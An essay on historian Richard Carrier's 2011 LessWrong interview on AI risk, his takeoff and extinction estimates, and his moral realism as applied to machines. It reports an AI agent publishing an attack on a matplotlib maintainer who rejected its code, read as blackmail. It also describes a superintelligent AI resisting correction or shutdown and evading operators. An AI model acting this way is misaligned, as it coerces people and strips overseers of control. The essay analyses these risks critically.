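# Richard Carrier on Friendly AI, moral realism and machine values

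## Who Richard Carrier is and how the 2011 interview came about

Richard Carrier is an American historian of the ancient world who also writes on atheism and philosophy. In 2011 he answered questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence for LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. He expected AI to cause deadly accidents and supported research into making it safe, though he thought it had almost no chance of exterminating humanity. He has also argued, on his blog for years and in a 2025 journal paper, that moral truths bind every rational being, which would include a rational machine. If he is right, a sufficiently rational AI would arrive at decent values, and part of the usual case for fearing superhuman machines would need rethinking.

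According to the author's note on his blog, Richard Carrier has a doctorate in ancient history from Columbia University and works on the origins of Christianity, Greek and Roman thought (especially ancient science and technology), and modern naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. He is not an AI researcher. *Sense and Goodness without God* (2005) lays out a complete naturalist worldview, from the theory of knowledge to politics. *Proving History* (2012) covers historical method. In *On the Historicity of Jesus* (2014), he applies that method to argue that Jesus probably never existed, a conclusion that nearly all specialists reject. Most of his writing about minds, machines and morals is in long, combative blog posts, often replies to named opponents.

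### Kruel's interview series

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, ran the interviews from 2011 to 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects them along with the email Kruel sent to recipients. Kruel addressed each one as "a noted expert" and said the purpose was to estimate how aware academics were of risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine about as capable as a human across most kinds of thinking. Kruel also said the project was informal, meant for a blog, and not backed by a publication or university.

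Kruel asked Carrier seven questions. The first three were by what year he would give a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, and whether a human-level machine could rewrite itself into something vastly more intelligent within hours, days or five years. The next two were whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, and how the danger compared with others such as advanced nanotechnology. The last two were about the current level of awareness and any milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. A later version of the list replaced the nanotechnology comparison with a question about how much harder it would be to get from human-level AI to something substantially better.

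Many of the respondents built learning machines for a living. Shane Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, Jürgen Schmidhuber was a pioneer of neural networks, and Michael Littman worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But Kruel also approached people from outside the field, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Carrier, a historian, fits a survey of academic perception better than a panel of forecasters, and his dates for AGI deserve no special weight next to Legg's. He told Kruel at the start that he followed and supported the Singularity Institute's work on this issue. He had heard the institute's case and agreed that the problem deserved attention, but he still rejected its most alarming conclusion.

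### Friendly AI and the fear of a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, a small research group, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Kruel was putting the institute's questions to people on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky also started.

"Friendly AI" was the institute's name for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. A weak machine with slightly wrong goals is only a nuisance, because its owners can switch it off and repair it. But a machine much cleverer than its owners could foresee the repair and prevent it, since having its goals changed would stop it from achieving the goals it has now. It would not need to bear anyone ill will to do harm. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for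 something else.

The time people would have to notice a mistake depends on the speed of the takeoff, an AI's rise from human-level to far superhuman ability. Writing better AI software is an intellectual task, so a machine as good at it as its designers could improve its own design, and each version would be better at making the next improvement. People could watch, test and intervene if each round took months, but if rounds took minutes, the machine would reach superhuman ability with whatever goals it had at the start. This is why the institute wanted the problem of goals solved first.

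Yudkowsky presented the fast version as a possibility. In a list of premises that Econlib (2016) published with replies from one of its bloggers, he wrote that under scenarios "more plausible than not", AIs might gain capability very rapidly, end up far ahead, or both, though a deliberate effort might prevent it. The blogger disagreed, and thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky over "foom", the nickname for a sudden takeoff. Carrier's own estimates of takeoff depend on how quickly anyone could build and debug the hardware.

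The worry about goals rests on what philosophers now call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips, and greater intelligence would not change its goal. Carrier is a moral realist, which means he thinks some moral statements are true whatever anyone believes about them. Moral realism alone is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an intelligent machine could know moral facts and ignore them. To get from realism to a well-behaved machine, Carrier needs the stronger claim that moral facts give every rational agent a reason to act on them, which he accepts.

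### Reasoning by Bayes' theorem

Carrier came to probability as a convert. Carrier recalls being "entirely hostile" to Bayesian epistemology until a long private argument with one of its defenders. Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and uses Bayes' theorem to determine how far new evidence should shift it. In its simplest form the theorem reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

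The prior odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its denial, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which a reasonable person should hold afterwards. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however much of it there is.

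Carrier's work on Jesus gives a small example. In the letter to the Galatians, Paul mentions meeting James, "the brother of the Lord". Most readers take this to mean that Jesus had a brother and therefore existed. Carrier thinks Paul may have meant a fellow Christian. In the comments to *Hypothesis* (2019), a post defending Bayesian reasoning, he told a reader that in *On the Historicity of Jesus* he counted the phrase as at most twice as likely if Jesus existed than if he did not (a ratio of 2/1), and at the other extreme as half as likely (1/2).

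To set the prior, Carrier imagines putting every figure as heavily mythologised as Jesus into a hat and drawing one at random. The chance of drawing a real person is 1 in 3 at best, which makes the prior odds 1/2. With the generous ratio, the odds that Jesus existed are 1/2 × 2/1 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. With the stingy one, they are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, a probability of 20 percent. Carrier describes repeating this step in the book, multiplying by one such ratio for each body of evidence. Strong evidence can outweigh a low prior. Julius Caesar would have started at the same 1 in 3 had he been in the hat, but the evidence for him would have pushed the odds to millions to one in favour.

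Only the inputs to the arithmetic are open to dispute. The spread between 20 and 50 percent comes entirely from how one reads a single phrase. In *Richard Carrier's "Proving History"*, Neil Godfrey (2012), a blogger quite sympathetic to Carrier's project, wondered whether the theorem could do more than patch over a shortage of evidence. A reader commenting on the review objected that individuals would still be supplying the probabilities. A commenter on Carrier's own blog argued, more technically, that "Jesus existed" is a one-off proposition, not a sample from a population, so nobody knows how to assess its probabilities.

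Carrier has two replies. The first is that historians already use such probabilities whenever they write "very likely" or "almost certainly", and numbers only make their meaning explicit. The second is that a prior is always an estimate of a base rate, the frequency with which similar claims have turned out true in the past, and that where no evidence favours either side the only defensible prior is 0.5. The first reply seems right. The second works well for breast cancer, where doctors have counted the cases, but less well where cases are harder to count, because somebody has to decide which past cases are similar. In 2011 there were no previous superhuman machines from which to estimate a base rate, and Bayes' theorem does not determine whether the right reference class for AI is earlier industrial accidents or arrivals of a new dominant species.

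All this made Carrier a good fit for LessWrong, where Bayes' theorem was central to how people thought about reasoning. Kruel's questions presuppose that a careful person can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Many academics would object to that, but Carrier did not. He also shares with many of the site's writers the view that two people with the same evidence cannot rationally disagree. He gave this view on his blog when answering the questions from a published survey of philosophers, and his reason was that every disagreement comes from unequal information or someone's fallacy. If that holds for values as well as facts, it comes close to implying that a rational machine and a rational human would agree about morality.

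### A mind is something a brain does

Carrier's moral theory appeals to what would satisfy a rational agent. It can apply to a machine only if the machine can be satisfied, so his view of consciousness matters here.

Carrier is a physicalist about the mind, which means he thinks mental states and processes are states and processes of the brain. The philosopher Grant Bartley objected that experiences are nothing like brain cells, and Carrier replied that this confuses an object with a process. A drive to Ohio is not a car, and nobody would find it by taking the engine apart, but producing one requires only the car and the road. Likewise, a mind is something a brain does. If the process is what matters, another device that ran the same process would also have a mind. Philosophers call this view functionalism, and Carrier accepts it along with the identity of mind and brain, seeing no real difference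 between the two. He also thinks that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would survive.

The philosopher John Searle argued against that step with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Carrier replies that the man only moves things around, like the blood supply in a brain, and that a rulebook rich enough to do what Searle describes would be the part that understands.

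Carrier agrees that explaining qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red or the nastiness of pain, is a real and unsolved problem, and expects the solution to be physical. In *Touch, All the Way Down*, he hypothesizes that there is something it is like for any computer to tell things apart, such as light from dark, but that nobody feels it unless the computer also computes a person, a model of itself as the one having the experience. On this account, all the senses are elaborations of touch. Pain feels bad because the brain is computing an intense dislike that one cannot ignore, and pleasure is the computed result of liking and desiring. If the hypothesis is right, a machine with a self-model and the right circuits would like and dislike things in the full sense, and could find its existence satisfying or miserable. Carrier says no one can test the hypothesis yet.

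Carrier expects engineers to solve the problem of qualia by building conscious AIs, changing their circuits and asking them what they experience. He says the engineers should ask the AIs' permission first and make sure the experiments don't torment them, because such machines would be "people in every moral sense of the term".

*What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that 39 percent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey thought some future AI systems would be conscious, and 3 percent thought the systems of the time already were. In the same survey, 27 percent agreed with Carrier that a person survives uploading, while 54 percent said the person dies.

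The classic argument against physicalism comes from David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagines a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. If such a zombie is possible, the physical facts do not settle whether anyone is conscious. Carrier asks what the zombie would say if someone asked whether it sees red. If it says no, it behaves differently from the original. If it says yes but is lying, its brain must be doing something different from the original's. The remaining option is that it sincerely but wrongly believes it is seeing red, and Carrier sees no difference between believing that and seeing red. His argument depends on this last step, which Chalmers would reject because he thinks the zombie has the belief without the experience. Carrier has shown what a physicalist should say about zombies, but he has given a dualist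 little reason to agree.

A more awkward objection to machine consciousness, which a physicalist can accept, is that experience may be entirely physical and still depend on the particular material brains are made of. Neurons pass electrical signals to each other, but they also work through low-level chemistry, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, and a chip may be unable to reproduce what that chemistry does without copying the chemistry itself. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes seriously the possibility that consciousness requires biological processes that silicon could never replicate, and argues that we do not know whether it does. Carrier concedes that brains are analog and partly chemical, and so are not digital computers. But he argues that a digital computer should still be able to reproduce the same information process once somebody has worked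 out what that process is.

That answer assumes that the information process produces experience, which is the point in dispute. Carrier's plan to ask the machine would not settle it either, because a system that had learned to talk from human writing would describe the redness of red whether or not it saw anything. Schwitzgebel warns that the humanlike manner of current AI might be mimicry without any experience. A large minority of philosophers share Carrier's view, and he may well be right, but his later reasoning about what a rational machine would find satisfying relies on that view.

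## The 2011 estimates of takeoff, extinction and the need for Friendly AI

Carrier told Kruel there was a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2080, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. No such machine existed by 2020, which is consistent with his 10 percent estimate. By the end of 2026, many forecasters expected human-level AI within a few years, earlier than his 50 percent date of 2040, although some still put it around then.

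Carrier doubted that anyone would see AGI coming. He thought it would emerge gradually from assistants like Siri, then Apple's new voice assistant, and that people would argue about when, or whether, it had arrived. The closest things to milestones he could offer were a machine at the level of an animal, such as a robot cat that behaved exactly like a real one, and a version of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, that could learn on its own but still only answer questions. He gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years of an AI as capable as a well-trained dog, 25 percent within ten, 50 percent within twenty and 90 percent within forty.

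### How fast a machine could improve itself

Carrier thought the speed of a takeoff would depend on when it began. If someone switched on a human-level AI the next day, he put the chance of a takeoff within hours or days close to zero. With a willing funder, he put it at 33 percent or more within five years, 67 percent or more within ten and 90 percent or more within twenty-five. If the first AGI came fifty years later, when people could make and power new circuits in a single room with fairly cheap automation, he put the chance of a takeoff within days at 90 percent or more. He gave the same estimate for a takeoff within hours with the technology of the year 2500.

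His reasons rest on a distinction between intelligence and knowledge. Kruel had specified a very fast internet connection in his question, and Carrier replied that a connection can only add to what a mind knows. A machine that ran ten times as fast as a human brain could learn ten times as fast, as long as the data kept arriving. But once it had learned everything a human design team knows, it would be no smarter than the team. To get smarter, it would need better software or circuits, which somebody has to test and debug. Its only advantage would be that it could think through a design faster. The pace of improvement would still depend on manufacturing, electricity and continued human funding.

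This argument works better for circuits than for software, because a new chip has to be made before it can be tested, while a new program may need only time on an existing computer. One reader who commented on the interview had heard people argue that the hardware for human-level AI probably existed already and only the software was missing. Another agreed, but added that the hardware was still too slow and expensive to compete with people. If they were right, a machine could improve a good deal before it needed a factory. Carrier would answer that debugging any system is slow, which is true for human programmers but hard to assume for a machine that thinks much faster than they do.

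Carrier's estimates are also less reassuring when combined. He gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2080, and a straight line between the two leaves about a 30 percent chance that it arrives after 2060. If the cheap automation exists by then, he gives a 90 percent chance of a takeoff within days, so his estimates imply roughly a one in four chance of the scenario that most worried the Singularity Institute.

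### Two kinds of badly made AI

Carrier first set aside a kind of extinction he regarded as benign. He thought people would eventually find *Homo sapiens* obsolete and choose to become what he called *Homo cyberneticus*. He put the chance of this voluntary replacement at 90 percent or more if any AGI was developed. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would be complete by 2500, 50 percent by 3000 and 90 percent by 4000.

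For the involuntary kind, he distinguished two failures:

- (a) an AI that has more power than its makers think they gave it, and causes trouble;
- (b) an AI that has so much more power than they think that it can stop them from taking it away.

Carrier called (a) "probably inevitable". People would die, as they did on the *Titanic* and in the hijacked airliners of September 2001, and the survivors would quickly fix the problem. He thought (b) very improbable because AI depends on human infrastructure. It needs a power grid that people run, servers they can smash or bomb, and an internet they can shut down by hand. An AI would need years to build replacements, and people would notice and stop it. By the time any AI had its own robots, power supplies and factories, he expected humans to be turning into machines themselves, leaving no real difference between the two sides.

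Given (a), he put the probability of extinction below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Given (b), it was between 0.33 and 0.67. But (b) itself also had a probability below 10⁻²⁰. The total is

P(extinction) = P(extinction given a) × P(a) + P(extinction given b) × P(b)

If (a) is treated as certain and each range is taken at its top, this comes to 10⁻²⁰ × 1 + 0.67 × 10⁻²⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰. If (b) instead had a probability of 1 percent, the second term would be 0.67 × 0.01, or about 1 in 150, and the first term would be too small to matter. Even the bottom of Carrier's range would give about 1 in 300. Carrier agreed with the institute that an AI nobody could switch off would be about as likely as not to kill everyone. He disagreed about whether such an AI could exist, and he based that disagreement entirely on the infrastructure argument.

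The argument is quite good for 2011, when no computer could have kept itself running for long against determined opposition. It is weaker for later dates, because the automation that would let a machine rebuild itself in a single room would also make it less dependent on people. Carrier's fallback, that humans will be merging with machines by then, fits badly with his own dates. He gave the replacement of *Homo sapiens* only a 10 percent chance of being complete by 2500, more than four centuries after the time when he expected takeoffs to take days. The transition could begin much earlier than it ends, but he gave no reason to think it would begin in time.

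The argument also assumes that people would recognise the danger and act together. An AI that could earn money or persuade people that it was useful and harmless would not need its own power stations, because its users would keep the existing ones running.

### Can anyone be that sure?

Several commenters on LessWrong thought the probabilities wildly overconfident, and Carrier's own Bayesian method shows why. Raising the probability of (b) from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁸. That is equivalent to about sixty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if (b) is true as if it is false. Two to one was the most Carrier would allow for Paul's phrase about the brother of the Lord. Someone who really held the 10⁻²⁰ view could watch AI systems evade their operators for years and remain practically certain that people would always regain control.

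Lowering the probability of (b) from any ordinary starting point to 10⁻²⁰ takes similarly strong evidence against it, and Carrier has one informal argument. Suppose he is 99.9 percent sure that the argument is sound, and that (b) has a 1 percent chance if it isn't. Then the probability of (b) is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a hundred thousand. That is still fairly optimistic, but it is a thousand trillion times his figure.

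One commenter partly defended Carrier by noting that he had described (a) as the kind of failure in which "we will prevail". Extinction given (a) is then nearly ruled out by definition, so giving it a tiny probability is harmless. The commenter called this "fancy footwork", which seems fair. It also doesn't support the probability of (b), which is a claim about the world.

Carrier separately argued that the extinction figure could stay low even with no deadline, because an AI that doesn't kill everyone at its first opportunity becomes less likely to do so each year, which limits the total risk. That might be true of a single machine, but companies keep building new ones, and each will have its own first opportunity.

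Carrier was just as dismissive of other existential risks. He said they were all so improbable that ranking them was pointless, though he then ranked asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes far above anything humans might do. One reader found this sensible, because scientists can put error bars on external risks such as asteroid strikes but have no record of self-inflicted extinctions to count. Another replied that nuclear war alone must have put the risk of man-made extinction above 10 percent for most of the Cold War. That estimate was too high because, as a third commenter pointed out, the risk also depends on the probability that a nuclear war would kill everyone, which researchers on nuclear winter thought very unlikely with existing arsenals. This commenter still disagreed with Carrier's ranking, judging nuclear war a greater existential risk over the next century than natural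 disasters, and thought it unreasonable to put the chance of extinction from engineered diseases below one in a billion.

### Ordinary risks and the expert watching Siri

Carrier argued that this ranking should matter little in practice. He thought ordinary risks, which kill thousands or millions of people without ending the species, were "billions upon billions" of times more likely than extinction. Reducing them also reduces the extreme risks, since keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists makes nuclear annihilation less likely too. He put the existential risk from AI near zero, but thought its ordinary risks were close to certain and so deserved full attention.

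The near-certainty has held up well. OSNews reports that Scott Shambaugh rejected a proposed code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs, because it was obviously AI-written and the project did not allow such contributions for that task. The AI agent replied that it had published an article attacking Shambaugh for "gatekeeping", which OSNews took as an attempt to blackmail him into accepting the code. This is a small-scale example of failure (a), and nobody had to bomb a server in response. It is weak evidence about (b), because a system that people can still overrule looks much the same whether or not they will be able to overrule its successors.

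When Kruel asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, Carrier said yes, but his specific recommendation was that every AGI project have an expert who assesses the risks at each step and makes sure safeguards are in place. He worried that Siri might not have one. He thought Siri's chance of becoming an AGI within ten years could be as high as 1 percent unless Apple was limiting its processing space. He estimated that a single expert with real authority would cost at most $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, which he considered trivial for a company with billions in cash.

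The safeguards would also be cheap. Apple could cap Siri's computing space and make it unable to rewrite its own core software. Carrier suggested finding the other weak points by imagining that an army of human hackers had taken control of Siri through a million terminals, and asking what they could do. This is good advice because it requires no theory of machine motives and would be worth following even if human hackers were the only threat.

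Carrier thought proofs of friendliness could wait until an AGI existed. He wanted developers to limit its power when it first appeared, then learn how to make it friendly, then provably friendly, and finally provably safe. He treated safety as a further step because a friendly AGI could still be dangerous. He expected the AGI itself to help with this work. He compared researchers working before an AGI existed to people trying to design a safe ship without having built or seen any vessel, and without knowing the laws of buoyancy. In the meantime, he wanted much more spending on the study of moral decision-making, mainly because it would help people understand and improve each other.

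The ship analogy has some merit, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working models, which nobody could have run in 2011. But shipbuilders could lose a ship and build a better one, whereas the institute was worried that a first failure would leave nobody to try again. Limiting power first makes sense if (b) is nearly impossible, but if (b) has a 1 percent chance, the plan relies on the controls that might fail.

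Carrier's timing also depends on people knowing when AGI has arrived. He told Kruel that once AGI existed, the need to invest heavily in safety would be "universally obvious", but he also expected people to keep debating whether it existed. If they do, the time for that investment could pass before they agree.

### Later remarks on boxing and chatbots

Carrier's view of extinction has barely changed since 2011. Replying to readers of a 2025 blog post about his moral theory, he wrote "I am not an existential threat guy" and said he did not think hostile or friendly AI would destroy the world. But he did think it would do harm, and he compared choosing an AI's starting values to designing a car or an oil refinery.

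In the same reply he said that "you cannot box an AI", and that anyone who thinks they can is too dangerous to be allowed to develop one. Boxing usually means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through channels its makers control. Carrier, though, was objecting to developers who restrict what information an AI can get, because a mind deprived of facts will reason its way to false conclusions about what to do. His 2011 advice about Siri was to restrict computing space and access to core software, which a developer could do without restricting information. He doesn't say whether his remark extends to confinement in general. If it does, he has given up part of the reason for thinking (b) so improbable.

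Carrier has changed his view more on what sort of program could become a mind. In 2011 he warned that Siri "could go sentient on its own" if nobody was managing it closely. In 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, a much more fluent chatbot, was a person, Carrier dismissed the claim with contempt. He argued that understanding requires models of things. On his account, a person who knows that houses usually contain toilets can work this out from a model of what toilets are for and what residents need, while LaMDA only calculated which words tend to occur together. He accepted that a machine which built and consulted the right models, including one of itself, would be conscious, and said engineers could tell the difference by inspecting what the program did.

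A reader objected that neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, keep no readable log of their reasoning and that nobody fully understands what they learn. Carrier answered that we can tell whether a network is doing statistics on words or modelling objects without decoding all of it. His answer is too hasty. A network trained to predict words might build models of what the words describe because doing so improves its predictions, and knowing what it was trained on would not show whether it had.

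By the time he wrote his long guide to using chatbots, Carrier was calling them "pseudo-AI". He says they leave out crucial facts, run separate subjects together and invent sources. In one of his good examples, Google's chatbot told him that he had accused Wallace Marshall, a debating opponent, of lying. It had confused Wallace with David Marshall, whom Carrier had accused. He recommends using such tools only to get roughly near an answer, and then checking everything. He also claims that science has proved they will never improve, and that they will never bring about the Singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence.

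Carrier's own evidence fits poorly with his claim about improvement. He had asked Google about "vulgar" manuscripts of Homer, a technical term for the popular text, and got a confused answer about the Latin Bible. A year later, he asked again and got a correct answer. After a reader pointed this out, he replied that the remaining gains came from human adjustments and that the systems had reached their peak. In July, he still wrote in *How to Use Pseudo-AI* (Carrier, 2026) that chatbots cannot reason and that their improvement was collapsing. He was wrong that the systems had peaked, since by the end of the year AI had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

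Carrier credits progress in mathematical software to the checking routines that humans build around the models. Even where he is right, this matters little for safety, because what a system can do to people depends on the whole system, including those routines.

The guide also bears on the infrastructure argument, though Carrier doesn't make the connection. In 2011 he was counting on people to notice when an AI was gaining too much power and to cut it off. In the guide, he complains that people trust chatbots far too readily, let them do their thinking, and leave themselves open to manipulation by whoever controls the output.

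## Goal theory: what Carrier means by a moral fact

In his 2011 estimates, Carrier relied on people being able to shut a machine down, whatever its values. His moral philosophy offers a different reassurance, because he thinks there are moral facts that apply to every rational agent, including a machine. How reassuring this is depends on what he means by a moral fact.

Carrier's view, which he calls goal theory, is built from hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "if you want G, you ought to do X." For example, a surgeon who wants her patient to live ought to close the wound after operating. Carrier points out that medicine and engineering establish oughts like this all the time, by finding out what people want and what will get it for them. He thinks moral oughts differ only in the goal, which is whatever a person would want above all else if adequately informed.

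In *Sense and Goodness without God* (2005), Carrier followed Aristotle in treating happiness as the one core value behind all the others. His chapter "Moral Facts Naturally Exist", in the 2011 anthology *The End of Christianity*, put the argument into formal syllogisms, which he says four philosophy professors reviewed. By 2013 he had replaced happiness with satisfaction with one's life, because people sometimes give up happiness for something they care about more. On this account, someone who would rather die than do something despicable is choosing the most satisfying of some very poor options.

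In the 2013 version, which defended a similar thesis by the writer Sam Harris, Carrier asked readers to treat the pursuit of satisfaction as a hypothesis about human beings and to set aside aliens and robots, which might have different moralities. He thought the claim might hold more widely but that this would be harder to prove. In 2025, replying to readers of his new paper, he went much further. He called it logically necessary that every informed, rational agent puts its own satisfaction first, since whatever end state a species preferred would be the most fulfilling one for it. This argument leaves the claim with almost no content. If "satisfying" just means "most preferred", the claim is true of every agent but doesn't tell us what any of them will prefer.

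### The argument of the 2025 paper

The paper came out of an invitation from the philosopher James Sterba, who, according to Debunking Christianity's *Richard Carrier, David Kyle Johnson, and I, Oh My!* (2025), asked several atheist writers for papers on ethics without God. Carrier's contribution, *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025), appeared in the journal *Religions*. Its central argument has two premises:

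1. Necessarily, true moral facts are the imperatives that override all others.
2. Necessarily, every rational agent has some true hypothetical imperatives that override all others.
3. Therefore, there are necessarily some true moral facts for every rational agent.

The conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

Carrier thinks nobody can avoid the definition in the first premise. Someone might instead define moral facts as, for example, the rules that do the most good for other people. If nothing overrides those rules, this definition picks out the same imperatives as his. If something does override them, people ought to do that instead, so it isn't true that they ought to follow the rules. He concludes that concern for others can't be part of the definition, and that we have to discover whether it is moral. He accepts that the evidence could in principle have favoured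 Ayn Rand, the novelist who considered selfishness a virtue.

This defence assumes that the only "ought" that matters is what an agent has most reason to do given its goals. People who think morality and self-interest can conflict would reject that. They would say that a man morally ought to repay a loan even if keeping the money would suit him better. Carrier takes much of his theory from the philosopher Philippa Foot, whose 1972 paper "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" argued that moral oughts depend on goals. But Foot concluded that a man who doesn't share those goals could be a villain without being irrational. She kept the ordinary content of morality and gave up the idea that it overrides everything else for everyone. Carrier keeps that idea, but thinks we still have to discover what morality requires.

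The second premise could fail in two ways. Some other kind of imperative might override the hypothetical ones, or there might be a rational agent with no goals.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is the usual candidate for another kind of imperative, one that binds people whatever they want. Carrier argues that it is a hypothetical imperative in disguise. To explain why anyone would obey it, Kant appealed to the "greater inner worth of his own person" that a man gains by doing so, and insisted that even the most hardened scoundrel wants this. The command therefore amounts to saying that you should obey if you want to be a person of greater worth. A Kantian could answer that the desire for inner worth explains why people obey the law, but that the law would bind them without it. Carrier's account of "ought" rules this out. He argues that saying you ought to do something means that you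 would do it if you knew the relevant facts and reasoned without fallacy. An imperative that would not move a perfectly informed and logical agent is therefore not true of that agent. If "ought" means this, Carrier's argument against Kant succeeds, but a Kantian has no reason to accept that definition.

Carrier says in the paper that a rational agent cannot be without goals, because by definition it has at least the goal of being rational. One reader objected that rationality is a method, which people use as long as it gets them what they want. Carrier replied that the derivation starts from any desire, since an agent that wants anything will get it more reliably by being rational. In the same way, a surgeon ought to sterilise her instruments even though sterilising is only a method.

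The reply is better than the appeal to definition, and it shows that any agent with desires has some true hypothetical imperatives. But it makes rationality a means to whatever the agent already wanted. To derive particular values, Carrier needs his "value cascade", a further argument that the goal of being rational leads step by step to other goals.

### Objective but not necessarily universal

Carrier thinks a moral fact can be objective even if it differs from person to person. In *Moral Realism* (Preposterous Universe, 2011), the physicist Sean Carroll describes one of Carrier's examples: it is a fact that bears are scary for you or me, but not for Superman. The fact is about how a bear relates to a particular creature, and nobody's opinion changes it. Carrier thinks moral facts are like this. He says that even if they differed for every individual, they would still be true for that individual,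 and his paper's thesis would stand. He counts this sort of relativism as a form of moral realism.

He also thinks much of morality depends on local conditions. If killing people always made them spring back to life, healed of all their ailments, murder would no longer be immoral. A civilised species of asexual jellyfish would have no sexual morality. He still expects some principles to hold everywhere, such as causing the least unnecessary harm, but in the paper he describes these as working examples and does not claim to have proved them.

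The syllogism implies that an alien or a machine has something it ought to do above all else, but not that this will be good for people. Carrier discusses a species of intelligent ants whose drones are so differently related to their queen that individual liberty has no place in their morality. Humans could offer them no rational argument against this. He expects the two species to get along anyway, because rational agents can nearly always find a bargain that suits both sides. But if the ants could survive only by eating people, and no bargain could prevent it, he accepts that total war would be the only rational response. Both sides would then be doing what they ought to do. He thinks such conflicts would be extraordinarily rare but warns that AGI could produce one, so someone could accept the whole 2025 proof and still fear a rational machine.

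### The case for compassion and honesty

Carrier makes a separate argument about what the moral facts are. He suggests that all the virtues may reduce to reasonableness, compassion and honesty, and that a well-informed agent would choose these three for its own benefit.

Part of Carrier's argument is about self-regard. If you become the sort of person you hate, consistency requires you to hate yourself, whereas becoming someone you like brings contentment. You could avoid the discomfort by deceiving yourself, but your contentment would then rest on a false belief, and Carrier says no true moral fact can follow from one. In *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, he offers psychopaths as evidence, citing psychological research for the claim that they are discontented. He explains this by saying that they miss the joys of compassion, have poor relationships and act against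 their own interests.

This probably describes most people well. But the appeal to consistency works only on someone who dislikes cruelty as a trait, not just being its victim. A poker player, for example, can hate being bluffed without thinking less of himself for bluffing. Similarly, the evidence on psychopaths may show that a person is worse off for lacking compassion, but not that he would be happier if he behaved kindly, since he would still lack the joys Carrier has in mind.

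The other part of the argument comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

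Repeating the game can change this. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate throughout a ten-round game and earn 30 points each. A constant defector who plays against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The defector still beats its partner, who gets 9, but earns less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating earns as much as defecting after two rounds and more from the third round on.

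The result depends on the partner and on how the game ends. These are one player's totals over ten rounds:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 30 | 30 |
| Defect every time | 14 | 50 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 32 |

So the case for steady cooperation assumes that the game is repeated, that players can't foresee the last round, and that a partner is able and willing to retaliate. These conditions hold for much of human life, because people meet again and warn each other about cheats. An agent too strong to fear retaliation would earn the most by constant defection, as the right-hand column shows.

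Carrier favours a modified version of tit-for-tat because the strict version handles mistakes badly. If one of two strict players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. His "modulated" version sometimes forgives a defection, which can end the retaliation, but permanently stops cooperating with players who keep exploiting its forgiveness. He says computer models show that this is the ideal behaviour in all possible systems, and cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments made tit-for-tat famous.

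That claim is too strong, because Axelrod himself proved that when future rounds matter enough, no single strategy is best against every opponent. Carrier can more safely say that being nice, retaliating and forgiving works well among players who behave similarly.

Behaving cooperatively is also different from being compassionate. Carrier connects the two by arguing that people who cultivate the right sentiments will follow the strategy more reliably. This is plausible for humans, who are bad at calculating and often give themselves away when they pretend. But he concedes in the same paper that an agent could in principle behave morally without any guiding virtues, by always obeying the true imperatives. An agent that calculated well enough could cooperate for as long as doing so served its interests, without caring about anyone.

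### Morality or prudence?

Carrier had argued that if your car is low on oil, the engine will seize up without it, and you don't want that to happen, then you ought to change the oil. Carroll objected that this leaves out the premise that we ought to do what brings about what we want, and he said no experiment could test that premise. In the comments on Preposterous Universe, Carrier complained that Carroll had ignored his definition of "ought". Carroll answered that even with that definition, he could never work out how to behave from facts and logic without a separate moral axiom.

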